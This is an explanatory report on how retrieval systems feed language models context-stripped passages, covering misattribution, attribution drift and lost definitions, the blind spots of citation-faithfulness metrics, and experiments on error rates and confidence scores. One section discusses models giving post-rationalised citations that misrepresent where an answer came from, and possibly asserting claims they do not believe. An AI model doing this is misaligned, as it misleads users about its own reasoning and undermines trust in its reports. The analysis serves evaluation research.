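# How retrieval of context-stripped passages distorts the judgments and honesty of language models

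## What does a passage lose when it is cut from its document?

To answer a question with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model then writes the answer. Developers use RAG because a model learns only from its training data, which stops at some date. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives a client's files and yesterday's news as examples of what the training data doesn't include.

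Retrieved passages are usually short extracts from longer documents, and an extract can lose text that readers need to understand it. The speaker may be named in the paragraph above, a key word defined ten pages earlier, or an error corrected in the paragraph below. A passage that reaches the model without such surrounding text or source details is called context-stripped. A model that uses one may misread it, attribute it to the wrong person, present an opinion as fact, or give it too much weight.

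### From document to answer

The system cuts each document into chunks, the pieces it will later search, before anyone asks a question. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, an engineering post by the company that makes Claude, puts the usual size at no more than a few hundred tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to that company's search service for developers, gives a larger default of 800 tokens, or roughly two pages, with each chunk repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before it.

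The overlap helps only over short distances. With these settings, two words at most 400 tokens apart always share at least one chunk, and two words 800 or more tokens apart never do. A contract can define a term dozens of pages before the clause that uses it. Even when two words share a chunk, the search may instead retrieve a neighbouring chunk that contains only one of them. The simplest systems also cut text at a fixed length, which Tang and colleagues say "severs content mid-thought".

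Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the retriever (the part of the system that selects chunks) turns the question into a vector as well and compares the two. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

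Here q is the vector of the question, c is the vector of the chunk, and a value near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% although it shares no words with the question, while a sentence about eating a delicious moon cake shares several words with it and scores 28%.

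Vector search can miss exact strings, such as error codes, so many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two lists. Some then add a reranker, a second model that processes the question with each shortlisted chunk to improve the order of the shortlist. In its own tests, Anthropic shortlisted 150 chunks and kept the best 20. The system pastes the remaining chunks into the prompt next to the question, and the language model, called the reader in this role, writes the answer. The developer decides how much information about a chunk's origin to give the reader. OpenAI's service returns each chunk with a similarity score and file name, and the developer's code then arranges the results for the reader.

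All of this scoring concerns how well a chunk matches the question. None of it tests whether a person could understand the chunk alone.

Models can now take in very long texts, so small collections don't need to be cut into passages. Anthropic's post recommends putting the whole collection in the prompt if it is under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. Larger collections do not fit. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) adds that usually only a fraction of a long document bears on any one question, and that longer inputs cost more and take more time.

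Web search also delivers passages cut from their documents. A search engine returns a snippet with each result, and a model can answer from the snippets without opening a page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) examines this behavior in detail. A model that opens a page may still get only parts of it. *Needle in the Web* (2025) describes a tool that splits each web page into pieces and returns only those that contain all or part of the snippet. Retrieval can also draw on earlier conversations. Tang and colleagues mention systems that look up a user's past questions to infer preferences, and one that searches the model's own past outputs. A stored line such as "I am allergic to penicillin" would come back without the conversation around it, which might have shown that the user was writing dialogue for a novel.

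### Five kinds of loss

*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines precisely when a rewritten sentence can stand alone in place of the original. People must be able to interpret the rewrite without any context, and it must have the same truth-conditional meaning that the original had in its context. Roughly, the two must be true in the same circumstances. Most, but not all, of what a chunk loses makes it fail one of these conditions.

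The easiest loss to see is that the chunk no longer identifies the people, things or times it refers to. Anthropic's example is "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which identifies neither the company nor the quarter. Choi and colleagues catalogue the edits that such sentences may need, such as replacing "she" with a name, expanding "Meg" to the character's full name, or adding "in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" after "all fights". Missing context can also cause retrieval errors. Hou and Chen (2026), in *ConTra*, describe a financial table whose heading, which gives the company and the year, is in another chunk. The retriever may then return a similar table from the wrong company, and a reranker that reads only the table cannot correct the mistake.

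A passage can also lose its date. Choi and colleagues assume that a sentence keeps its time and place when it is moved, so they leave "thus far" unchanged in a sentence about Croatia's best World Cup result. But a retrieved chunk may be years old. In an example from Walters and colleagues, a model searched once, opened no page and confirmed in August 2026 that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal, citing an old article on the company's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

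When the words that frame a claim fall outside the chunk, a reader may not be able to tell who is making the claim or whether the writer agrees with it. "The continents have never moved" could come from a history of geology, in a passage on what geologists believed before they accepted continental drift. Writers also quote people they disagree with, grant a premise for the sake of argument, and explain a rival view at length before they attack it. The framing is often one phrase at the start, and several paragraphs may depend on it. Choi and colleagues' definition of a stand-alone version also excludes what a speaker implies without stating it. In their example, someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and is told that the team's best result was reaching the 2018 final. The reply means no, but a reader has to know the question to see that. A stand-alone version can fully satisfy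 the definition without preserving that "no".

Third, a passage can lose the limits that its author set on a claim. "The treatment halved the number of deaths" seems to apply to patients in general, even if the sentence before it restricted the trial to patients over eighty in intensive care. This loss is harder to notice than a missing name because the sentence still looks complete. A careful reader who sees "the company" without a name can tell that something is missing and could decline to answer.

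Lost definitions are just as hard to spot. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in its Exhibit A. A later clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The contract does not require the distributor to report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. Someone who took the word in its ordinary sense would probably think it did, and nothing in the reporting clause shows that this sense is wrong. Wu and Xiao explain that writers leave out what they believe their audience already knows. A contract's drafter expects the audience to have read the definitions, so the drafter does not repeat them, and does not anticipate a model that receives only one clause.

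The last loss, of provenance and later rebuttal, can leave a sentence's meaning intact and still change what anyone should conclude from it. Provenance is who said something, where, when and in what kind of document. "Side effects are rare" deserves more weight in a regulator's assessment than in an advertisement. The next paragraph may also rebut a passage, for example by reporting that three later trials failed to find the effect it describes. Choi and colleagues' definition does not cover this loss, since a sentence can be clear and keep its truth conditions even if the document discredits it two lines later. A file name beside the chunk restores a little of the provenance, but it does not identify a person whom the document quotes.

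How much a passage loses depends on the kind of document it comes from. In a pilot study, Choi and colleagues found encyclopedia articles much easier to split into self-contained pieces than news or literary text, because encyclopedia writers address a general audience and assume little prior knowledge. News reports are full of quotations, disputes and new developments in ongoing stories, which are harder to understand out of context.

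### A dam that "cannot fail"

Suppose that a newspaper prints the following article about an invented dam.

> Residents of the Selwick valley asked the water minister, Helen Marsh, on Tuesday whether the dam above their homes was safe. Marsh replied, "The dam cannot fail. It has stood for sixty years and it will stand for sixty more." Two engineers who maintained the dam until last year disagree. They say its drains no longer work. In March, an official inquiry found cracks in the east wall.

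An 800-token chunk would hold the whole article, but some systems index documents by the paragraph or even the sentence, and a web snippet may be just as short. The minister's two quoted sentences could then form a separate chunk. Suppose a user asks, "Could the dam fail?" The quotation is close to the question in wording and meaning, so the retriever may well rank it above the paragraph on the inquiry, which mentions neither the dam nor failure.

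One possible answer is "Engineers say that the dam cannot fail." This is misattribution, which means crediting a claim to a person or document that did not make it. It could come from guesswork, since engineers are likely to talk about dams. It could also happen because the retriever returned the paragraph about the engineers too, and nothing in the prompt marks the change of speaker between the two adjacent chunks. "The newspaper says that the dam cannot fail" is wrong in a subtler way, because the newspaper printed the claim but did not make it.

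The reader may instead drop the speaker and write "The dam cannot fail." Attribution drift is when someone's claim becomes a plain statement of fact in this way. Every word of the answer comes from the article, but the journalist never asserts that the dam cannot fail.

Suppose the chunk had kept the minister's name, and the reader answers, "The water minister has confirmed that the dam cannot fail, so residents need not plan for a flood." The answer names the right speaker but trusts the claim too much. This error is deference, which here means adopting a claim because the system retrieved it or because it bears an authoritative label, when the evidence does not support it. The only evidence in the chunk is that the dam has stood for sixty years, which is weak support for "cannot". The engineers and the inquiry, which are the reasons for doubt, are in other chunks. Restoring the speaker's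 name, one remedy developers have tried, would therefore not be enough to prevent this error, and an impressive title might even encourage it.

### Faithful, factual and honest

Whether "The dam cannot fail" counts as an error depends on what one compares it with. Faithfulness is the agreement of an answer with the text that the reader received. Factuality is its agreement with the world. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, state the difference as two rules for marking an answer against a reference text R:

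- The answer is unfaithful if it contains any claim that R does not support.
- The answer is factually wrong if it contains any claim that R contradicts, or any specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is untrue.

Valjakka and colleagues are mainly concerned with correct answers that add a true detail missing from R, which breaks the faithfulness rule but not the factual one. Context-stripped passages produce the reverse case, a false answer that R supports. The factual rule also assumes that R is correct, because it counts any contradiction of R as an error. That makes sense when R is an answer key, as it is in the question sets they study. If R is the minister's quotation, the same rule would mark down a model for warning that the dam could fail.

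Wu and Xiao distinguish another standard for judging answers, the full source document. Some answers seem correct given the supplied text, and the error shows only when someone reads the rest of the document. The table applies both standards to the dam example, assuming the reader received only the quotation.

| Answer | Does the chunk support it? | Does the whole article support it? |
|---|---|---|
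| The dam cannot fail. | Yes, in the same words | No: this is one person's view, and others dispute it |
| The water minister says that the dam cannot fail. | No: the chunk names no speaker | Yes |
| An inquiry found cracks in the dam. | No | Yes |
| Engineers say that the dam cannot fail. | No | No: the engineers disagree |

A check that compares answers only with the chunk would therefore pass the first answer and reject the two that match the article. Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness is often the intended target in RAG. That target is reasonable only to the extent that the retrieved text represents its source.

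Honesty, by contrast, depends on how a model's statements relate to its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, defines a model as inaccurate if its belief is false. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model intends its audience to accept as true. "Belief" here means the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. A model can therefore be wrong but honest, as when it takes the minister's words at face value and repeats them in good faith.

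The distinction is harder to draw when a model has prior knowledge. Suppose the reader learned about the cracks during training. The quotation then creates a knowledge conflict, in which retrieved text contradicts what the model already learned. If the reader still answers that the dam cannot fail, it may have changed its belief because of the new text, or it may have stated something it does not believe. The answer alone does not show which. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that offer "new evidence" from their test for this reason, but retrieval systems routinely supply new evidence.

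A citation is also a claim about the model itself, because it suggests that the model took the sentence from the cited source. Suppose the model recalls the inquiry from training, writes that the dam has cracks, and only then finds the newspaper article and cites it. The article supports the sentence, so the citation is correct in the ordinary sense, but it is post-rationalised because the article did not help to produce the answer. Wallat and colleagues (2025), whose work Walters and colleagues summarise, distinguish between a source that supports a claim and a source that actually produced the answer. The post-rationalised citation misleads the user about how the model works. Someone who relies on it will expect a different answer if the newspaper corrects its story, and may not get one.

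Under the norms Anthropic publishes for Claude, the model should sincerely assert only what it believes and should not lie about itself or its reasoning. It also should not try to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. A post-rationalised citation can be technically true and still give a false impression of where the answer came from. It is less clearly a lie. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is intended to deceive. A model may have no accurate view of what produced its answer, in which case it misleads the user about itself without lying by this definition.

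## How is faithfulness to sources measured, and what do the measures miss?

The usual measures of faithfulness test whether a source supports an answer, but not whether the answer came from that source. Most derive from a standard called attributable to identified sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google Research developed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021).

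### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues call a system's sentence s attributable to the text P it cites, such as an encyclopedia paragraph, if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to P, s". Because the meaning of a sentence often depends on the conversation around it, the test applies to a version that can stand alone, much like the rewrites of Choi and colleagues. For example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "He was 25 years old." The sentence to test is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A paragraph with his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports it, because the listener may do the subtraction. A sentence fails if its meaning is unclear even with the conversation. The test doesn't measure whether P is true or reliable,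 which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures.

This test can catch errors caused by lost context when applied strictly. Under the instructions for human raters, an answer is not fully attributable if its wording is misleading or it lacks important context. Raters with the whole newspaper article should therefore reject "The dam cannot fail."

However, the result depends on how much text P contains. Rashkin and colleagues gave raters the whole news article when testing summaries, but only a single sentence from Wikipedia in one of their two conversation tasks. Raters could flag a source that was too short to be clear, for instance because it didn't show who "she" was, and the final scores excluded flagged items. Excluding them makes sense for comparing text generators, but it removes some of the most context-stripped passages from the results. In the single-sentence task, raters flagged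 4% to 8.5% of answers, depending on the system. Raters could also flag garbled text, so the share due to missing context is unknown.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the test in a benchmark called ALCE. It has 3,000 questions, such as "How do student loans affect getting a mortgage?" The system retrieves 100-word passages from Wikipedia or a large web collection, and the model cites them after each sentence of its answer. Gao and colleagues chose 100 words because people can check short passages more easily and more of them fit into the context windows of the models of the time.

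An entailment model takes the place of the listener. This is a program trained to decide whether one text implies another. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the program decides that passage P implies sentence s, and φ(P, s) = 0 if not. ALCE then defines two scores:

- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence that has at least one citation and whose cited passages, joined together, imply it. Otherwise it is 0. The recall of an answer is the average over its sentences.
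- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and the sentence's other citations imply s without it. The precision of an answer is the average over its citations.

Suppose a sentence about Harrison's age cites three passages: one with his birth date, one with the album's release date, and one about his guitar. Together they imply the sentence, so recall is 1. Neither date is enough alone, but both of those citations count as relevant because removing either would leave the sentence unsupported. The guitar passage adds no support, so precision is 2/3.

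With five passages per question, the ChatGPT model of early 2023 had a recall of 73.6% on one set of factual questions and 51.1% on a set of "how" and "why" questions. Gao and colleagues checked the scoring against human judgments using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Agreement was lower for precision partly because the program only marks support as present or absent, while people also recognise partial support.

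The human raters saw a sentence and the passages it cited, but not the articles the passages came from. Their agreement with the program is evidence that it interprets a passage roughly as people do, but not that the passage represents its article fairly.

ALCE is still in use. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1% for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. Many newer evaluations use a general language model as the judge. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares such a judge with human assessors on 45 systems' answers to 36 queries. RAGChecker, as described in *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026), tests individual claims for entailment to determine whether the retriever or the reader caused an error. These methods change the judge or the unit of text, but they still test whether a supplied text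 supports a claim.

### A perfect score for a half-wrong answer

Suppose a user asks whether the Selwick dam, an invented example, is safe. The system retrieves four chunks from four documents and writes a four-sentence answer with one citation per sentence.

| Sentence in the answer | Cited chunk | What the rest of the document adds | Chunk supports it | Document supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
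| The dam is 40 metres high. | "The dam is 40 metres high." | Nothing relevant | 1 | 1 |
| The dam cannot fail. | "The dam cannot fail. It has stood for sixty years and it will stand for sixty more." | These are a minister's words, and an inquiry found cracks | 1 | 0 |
| The operator must inspect the dam every month. | "The operator shall carry out an Inspection of the dam every month." | The contract defines "Inspection" as a remote reading of the water level | 1 | 0 |
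| Residents can get flood warnings by text message. | "Residents can sign up for flood warnings by text message." | Nothing relevant | 1 | 1 |

Each of the four sentences has a single citation that supports it, so citation recall and precision are both 100%. The full documents support only the first and fourth sentences, so the score against them is 50%.

Correcting the answer lowers its recall. Suppose the second sentence becomes "The water minister says that the dam cannot fail", and the third becomes "The operator must take a remote reading of the water level every month". All four sentences now agree with the documents, but recall drops to 50% because the chunks do not name the minister or mention a remote reading.

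This matters when developers use the score to choose between answers. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest recall. On the "how" and "why" questions, recall rose from 51.1% to 69.3%. Human raters also found more of the sentences in the selected answers fully supported (59.7% against 50.8%), so the method removed some real citation errors. In the dam example, though, it would select the answer with two mistakes over the corrected one.

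A system can score well on faithfulness by copying its sources. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top passage as its answer and citing it. ALCE guards against this by also scoring fluency and checking answers against an answer key, but a company that monitors live questions usually has no key. Rashkin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in summaries from a system that only copied sentences. Raters found 90% of the summaries understandable and judged 99.4% of those attributable to the source article. These raters had the full article. A rater who has only the retrieved chunk can approve a copied sentence that the full document quotes in order to reject.

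Wu and Xiao classify errors by the standard for judging the answer and by whether the model's input contains the necessary evidence. They use this classification to show where the contract error belongs among the types of error that researchers usually distinguish.

| Type of error | Standard for judging the answer | Is the needed evidence in the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality error | The world | Not required |
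| Faithfulness error | The supplied text | Yes |
| Knowledge conflict | The supplied text against what the model learned | Yes, and it contradicts what the model learned |
| Missing local definition | The full source document only | No |

When a definition is missing, the model may have followed its input exactly, so the omission isn't a faithfulness error in the usual sense. The same reasoning applies to a missing speaker, qualification or rebuttal, although Wu and Xiao's table covers only definitions. They conclude that evaluations should check answers against the full source.

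### Showing the judge more text

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) shows the judge all the passages that the system retrieved, including those the answer does not cite. In one example, an answer cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the sentence, so the citation gets full marks on an entailment test even if the system also retrieved a physics book, whereas a judge who sees both sources can prefer the book.

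Xu and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,200 answers, with 10 retrieved passages per question. Raters first decided whether each sentence drew on the passages, the user's question, earlier sentences or the model's own knowledge. They then suggested changes to the citations and scored the citations from 1 to 5. These scores correlated at only 0.41 with ALCE-style recall for individual sentences, and at 0.73 with Xu and colleagues' own automatic measure, which uses GPT-4o. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because the human scores also reflect credibility and redundancy, which recall was not designed to measure.

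In the dam example, this wider view would help only if the retriever had also returned the paragraph about the inquiry, because retrieved passages are still extracts and can leave it out.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, compare citations with the web pages themselves. They took 11,200 question titles from 28 Stack Exchange communities, online forums where people ask about subjects such as law, medicine and programming. In March and April 2026 they put each question to ten models with web search from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They then downloaded the cited pages, keeping up to 50,000 characters of each, and had GPT-4o mini judge 761,495 citations in three ways:

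- **Alignment:** does the purpose of the page suit the question? An advertisement is a poor source for a factual question. This failed for 5.1% of citations.
- **Suitability:** is this type of source credible enough for the subject? One model answered a question about exercise after giving blood by citing a fitness app's blog, which it reproduced accurately. This failed for 27.1%.
- **Fidelity:** does the page support the citing sentence? This failed for 30.6%.

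Among answers with citations that could be judged, 71% to 96%, depending on the model, had at least one citation that failed in some way. Seo and colleagues call the overall pattern "verified misguidance" because the sources are real and accessible, which users may take as a sign that the answer is sound.

The fidelity rate combines two of the five labels the judge could assign, and it is easy to misread as a measure of lost context.

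| Label | Meaning | Share of citations | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim and agrees with it | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | The sentence is more certain or more general than the page | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed | The claim comes from a related passage about something else | 6.1% | Yes |
| Fabricated | The page does not contain the main claim | 24.5% | Yes |

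An answer that drops a qualification would usually be labelled "amplified", and one that repeats a view the page later rejects could be labelled "contradicted". The 30.6% figure includes neither label. Together they cover 8.2% of citations, which is probably a better, though still rough, guide to how often such errors occur. Seo and colleagues did not record which parts of a page each model had received, so we cannot tell whether a model that dropped a "may" ignored the word or never saw it.

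Some of the labels are doubtful too. GPT-5 cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for its claim that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The judge labelled this fabricated because the figure does not appear on the page. But the page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, and 1 − 0.921/146.6 is 99.4%. Rashkin and colleagues' definition allows arithmetic, so under it the page supports the figure. The page does not support the model's added remark that counting only deaths is a "trivially narrow standard".

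The differences between companies are also uncertain. Citations from Anthropic's models failed the fidelity check 12.9% of the time and those from OpenAI's 43.8%, but Seo and colleagues selected the text to check differently for each company. For OpenAI, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which may include a claim that the citation was not meant to cover. For Anthropic, they used a field named "cited_text", which in their fitness blog example matches the page almost word for word. If the field contains a quotation from the page, the citation would pass regardless of what the model wrote.

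Seo and colleagues regard all their rates as lower bounds. They could not download the pages behind 36.8% of citations, and the missing pages were disproportionately from forums and blogs. That is a good reason to think the suitability rate is too low, but the problems with the judge and the extracted sentences could make the fidelity rate either too high or too low.

### What human raters add and cost

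People can notice that a passage is ambiguous, follow a chain of quotations, and explain why they rejected an answer. Rashkin and colleagues used written explanations from a pilot to find common mistakes and revise their instructions. Five trained raters then judged each answer. Their agreement on attribution was moderate to high, with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance agreement, between 0.69 and 0.79.

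Trained raters still miss some gaps between an answer and its source. Two of the researchers re-rated 50 examples from each of two tasks and were stricter than the raters, mostly where the wording was vague. One answer said that the singer John Mayer had created a charity fund, but the matching sentence in the cited passage gave only the surname "mayer". The raters accepted the answer, but the researchers were not certain that the passage was about the same person. Raters who know the singer may fill in the first name without noticing. Rashkin and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem with unclear answers, so they hid the source until raters had decided whether the answer made sense on its own.

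The main drawback of human judgment is that it is slow. By the end of the project, raters took an average of 73 seconds to judge a conversational answer and 264 seconds to judge a summary, which came with a full news article. With five raters per item, that is about 6 minutes for an answer and 22 minutes for a summary. At those speeds, having a person judge every citation in *Verified Misguidance* once would take between 15,000 and 56,000 hours. Seo and colleagues instead had three people check 200 examples for each of the judge's tasks. The judge agreed closely with the majority on fidelity (kappa 0.858).

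A smaller study could measure the effect of lost context directly by having people rate each answer twice, first against the chunk the model received and then against the whole document. Gao and colleagues' raters saw only passages, and Seo and colleagues' judge saw only web pages, so neither study can show how many answers would pass the first check but fail the second.

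## How often do models misread a passage when the text that fixes its meaning is missing?

No study has measured how often models misread passages in everyday use because the text that fixes their meaning is missing. In 2026, Wu and Xiao ran the most direct experiment, withholding definitions from several models. Without the definitions, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of questions wrong when the source had given a common word a new meaning, and 4.2% when the word kept its usual one. Studies of financial and medical questions have found related errors, which are harder to express as a single rate.

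### Familiar words with special meanings

Wu and Xiao used multiple-choice questions with four options, each of which turns on what a term means in its source. A language model drafted the questions and answer keys from four kinds of material:

- invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group
- commercial contracts from CUAD, a public collection of 510 agreements
- the glossaries of 35 communities on the discussion site Reddit
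- the documentation of a decentralised exchange, a service for trading cryptocurrency without a central operator

Models answered each question with and without a definition. The invented vocabularies allow the cleanest comparison, because Wu and Xiao chose each word's type before generating any text. GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the same 456 questions. The table gives their error rates without the definition.

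| Type of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The last row is a rough estimate of how many questions the models would get wrong anyway. Hiding a redefinition raised the error rate about 30 percentage points above that baseline. The models still made fewer errors than the 75% expected from random guessing, so they often worked out the special meaning from how the passage used the word.

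Made-up words caused fewer errors than redefined ones, even though they were the rarest in the collection. A made-up word signals that the passage has its own vocabulary, but a redefined word looks familiar, and its usual meaning may fit one of the wrong options.

The OpenAI models could apply a new definition when they had one. Wu and Xiao tested this with 1,244 human-written questions from an earlier project. Each prompt gives a word a new meaning, which GPT-6-astra followed 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, 95.0%. The newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it 63.0% of the time, so some of its errors in the other tests may come from trouble applying definitions.

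GPT-5.6-terra answered one of the contract questions, the earlier example about reporting misuse of the "Trademarks", wrongly without the definition and correctly with it. The same happened when it was asked how long the required insurance must stay in force under a contract that defines "Term" as the period from the signing date to the end date.

Without definitions, GPT-5.6-terra would get an estimated 13.2% of the 6,529 contract questions wrong. It got 21.3% wrong in a sample of 1,500, but the estimate is lower because it corrects for the sample deliberately overrepresenting difficult questions.

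Passages retrieved from contracts commonly lack the relevant definition, but this often makes no difference to the model's answer. Wu and Xiao tried three ways of retrieving eight passages for each contract question, and the relevant definition appeared in only 29% to 44% of the sets. With one of these methods, 82.1% of the answers were still correct. Adding the definitions of all the terms the system detected raised this to 88.2%.

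The Reddit results are less clear. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash incorrectly answered 34.3% of questions about glossary terms and 23.5% of questions about other words from the same communities. GPT-6-astra's two error rates were almost equal, at 14.8% and 14.3%. GPT-6-astra may have learned much of this slang in training, though the experiment did not test that.

### How far these error rates can be trusted

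The answer keys are the main weakness. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both models supported the key for 18 questions on invented vocabularies and 13 on contracts, but only 3 on Reddit and 5 on the exchange. One of the two researchers then reviewed 27 questions and judged 14 invalid or insufficiently supported by the source. Most of the 27 were ones on which the checking models had disagreed, so the overall share of wrong keys can't be estimated from this review. These checks are still a good reason to rely mainly on the invented vocabularies.

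The questions also test the exact boundaries of definitions, which ordinary requests may seldom do. Wu and Xiao added definitions to two existing legal tests. In one, which asks a model to find particular clauses in a contract, the score changed by at most 0.3 points, but finding a clause may not require knowing exactly what its terms cover. In the other, which asks whether a contract supports a statement, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points. The models in the main experiment also had to pick an option, whereas a deployed system could ask the user, decline to answer or search again.

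Questions in finance exams often share a case description or table, which can be lost when a question is stored alone. For *FinExam-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 10,198 practice questions for two professional qualifications and found that 2,573 lacked material needed to answer them. They called a question hard if the average accuracy of 17 models on it was one third or less. Of the incomplete questions, 41% were hard, compared with 5% of the complete ones. Questions based on long cases may be harder even with the case included, so lost context probably explains only part of this gap.

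### Confidence scores miss many of these errors

If a model were less sure of its answer when a definition was missing, a system could look up terms only when the model was unsure. One way to test for uncertainty is to ask the same question several times. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered each of 761 questions about the invented vocabularies once, then ten more times with some randomness in word choice. Its first answer was wrong on 229 questions, and on 93 of these (41%), all ten further answers repeated the same mistake.

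Taking the most common of the ten answers corrected only 38% of the initial errors. It failed to correct 65% of the errors on redefined common words, compared with 43% of the errors on words with their usual meaning, although there were only 21 errors of the second kind.

Wu and Xiao also measured how well different warning scores separate wrong answers from correct ones. They used a statistic called AUROC:

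AUROC = P(score of a random wrong answer > score of a random correct answer)

A value of 1 means that every wrong answer has a higher warning score than every correct one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5. The table shows the results for two warning scores: disagreement among the ten answers, and the model's stated confidence, reversed so that low confidence counts as a warning.

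| Type of word | Disagreement among answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 0.557 | 0.463 |
| Made-up word | 0.641 | 0.715 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 0.603 | 0.644 |

For redefined words, both values are so close to 0.5 that the difference could be due to chance. Stated confidence worked better for made-up words, probably because an unfamiliar word is a reason for doubt. Contracts usually capitalise the terms they define, which is another clue, and a lawyer would know to look for the definition.

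Confidence can be more informative once a model has the missing text. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, reports a confidence score with each answer. On contract questions, the score's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.636 without a definition and 0.868 with a short explanation of the term. But the explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the remaining errors may have been easier to detect.

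Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, removed context in steps instead of all at once. The test used questions about short Wikipedia paragraphs, which van Buuren cut from the end. OpenAI's older and smaller GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times at every length. Van Buuren compared two measures of uncertainty, where pₖ is the share of the ten answers that gave answer k:

- confidence, the largest pₖ, which is the share of the most common answer
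- entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is 0 if all ten answers agree and grows as they spread over more alternatives

In a subset of 148 questions that depended on the paragraph, accuracy fell to 5% without any of the text, but average confidence was still 52%. Entropy followed the loss of accuracy more closely than confidence did, and van Buuren recommends it as the better measure. However, the subset favours entropy because it includes only questions whose answers varied when the paragraph was missing.

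In the full sample of 400, the model answered 41 questions correctly with the paragraph but gave a consistent wrong answer to each without it. One question asked what "AFC" stands for. The paragraph was about American football, where "AFC" means American Football Conference, but without it the model kept answering "Asian Football Confederation". The entropy of the model's answers is zero in such a case, as it is when a model repeats a correct answer.

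Larger models may not solve this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how models answer trivia and science questions without passages. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied from one attempt to the next became much rarer, but errors that a model repeated on every attempt did not. For one small model, an entropy-based detector had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors but 0.46 on the repeated ones, which is no better than chance (0.5).

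Tan and colleagues suggest checking one model's answers with a second model, because different models seldom repeated the same errors. When one model repeated an error, a larger model from another company also repeated it in only 9.6% of cases. In Wu and Xiao's tests with invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed wrong too, compared with the 29% expected if their mistakes were independent. The 9.6% and 78% are not directly comparable, because Wu and Xiao counted any wrong answer to the same question. But a missing definition can mislead any model that knows the word's usual meaning, so a second model given the same passage is likely to be a weaker safeguard here.

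Another approach is to check the passage before answering. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a passage sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for determining which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the passage was sufficient in 93% of 115 test cases. When the passage was insufficient, leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, but they often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

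This check would probably not detect that a definition is missing from the passage. The clause on reporting misuse of the Trademarks and the minister's claim that the dam cannot fail both support a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a passage as sufficient even if the answer it supports is false, because a system does not know the right answer in advance.

### What the missing definition repairs

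To find out which information helps, Wu and Xiao gave DeepSeek V4 Flash three explanations of each term in the invented vocabularies. The first was the source's definition, and the second was a summary that a model had drafted from the source. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the third itself, knowing the general field but without seeing the source.

| Text added to the question | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers made wrong |
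|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| The model's own explanation | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |
| Summary drafted from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
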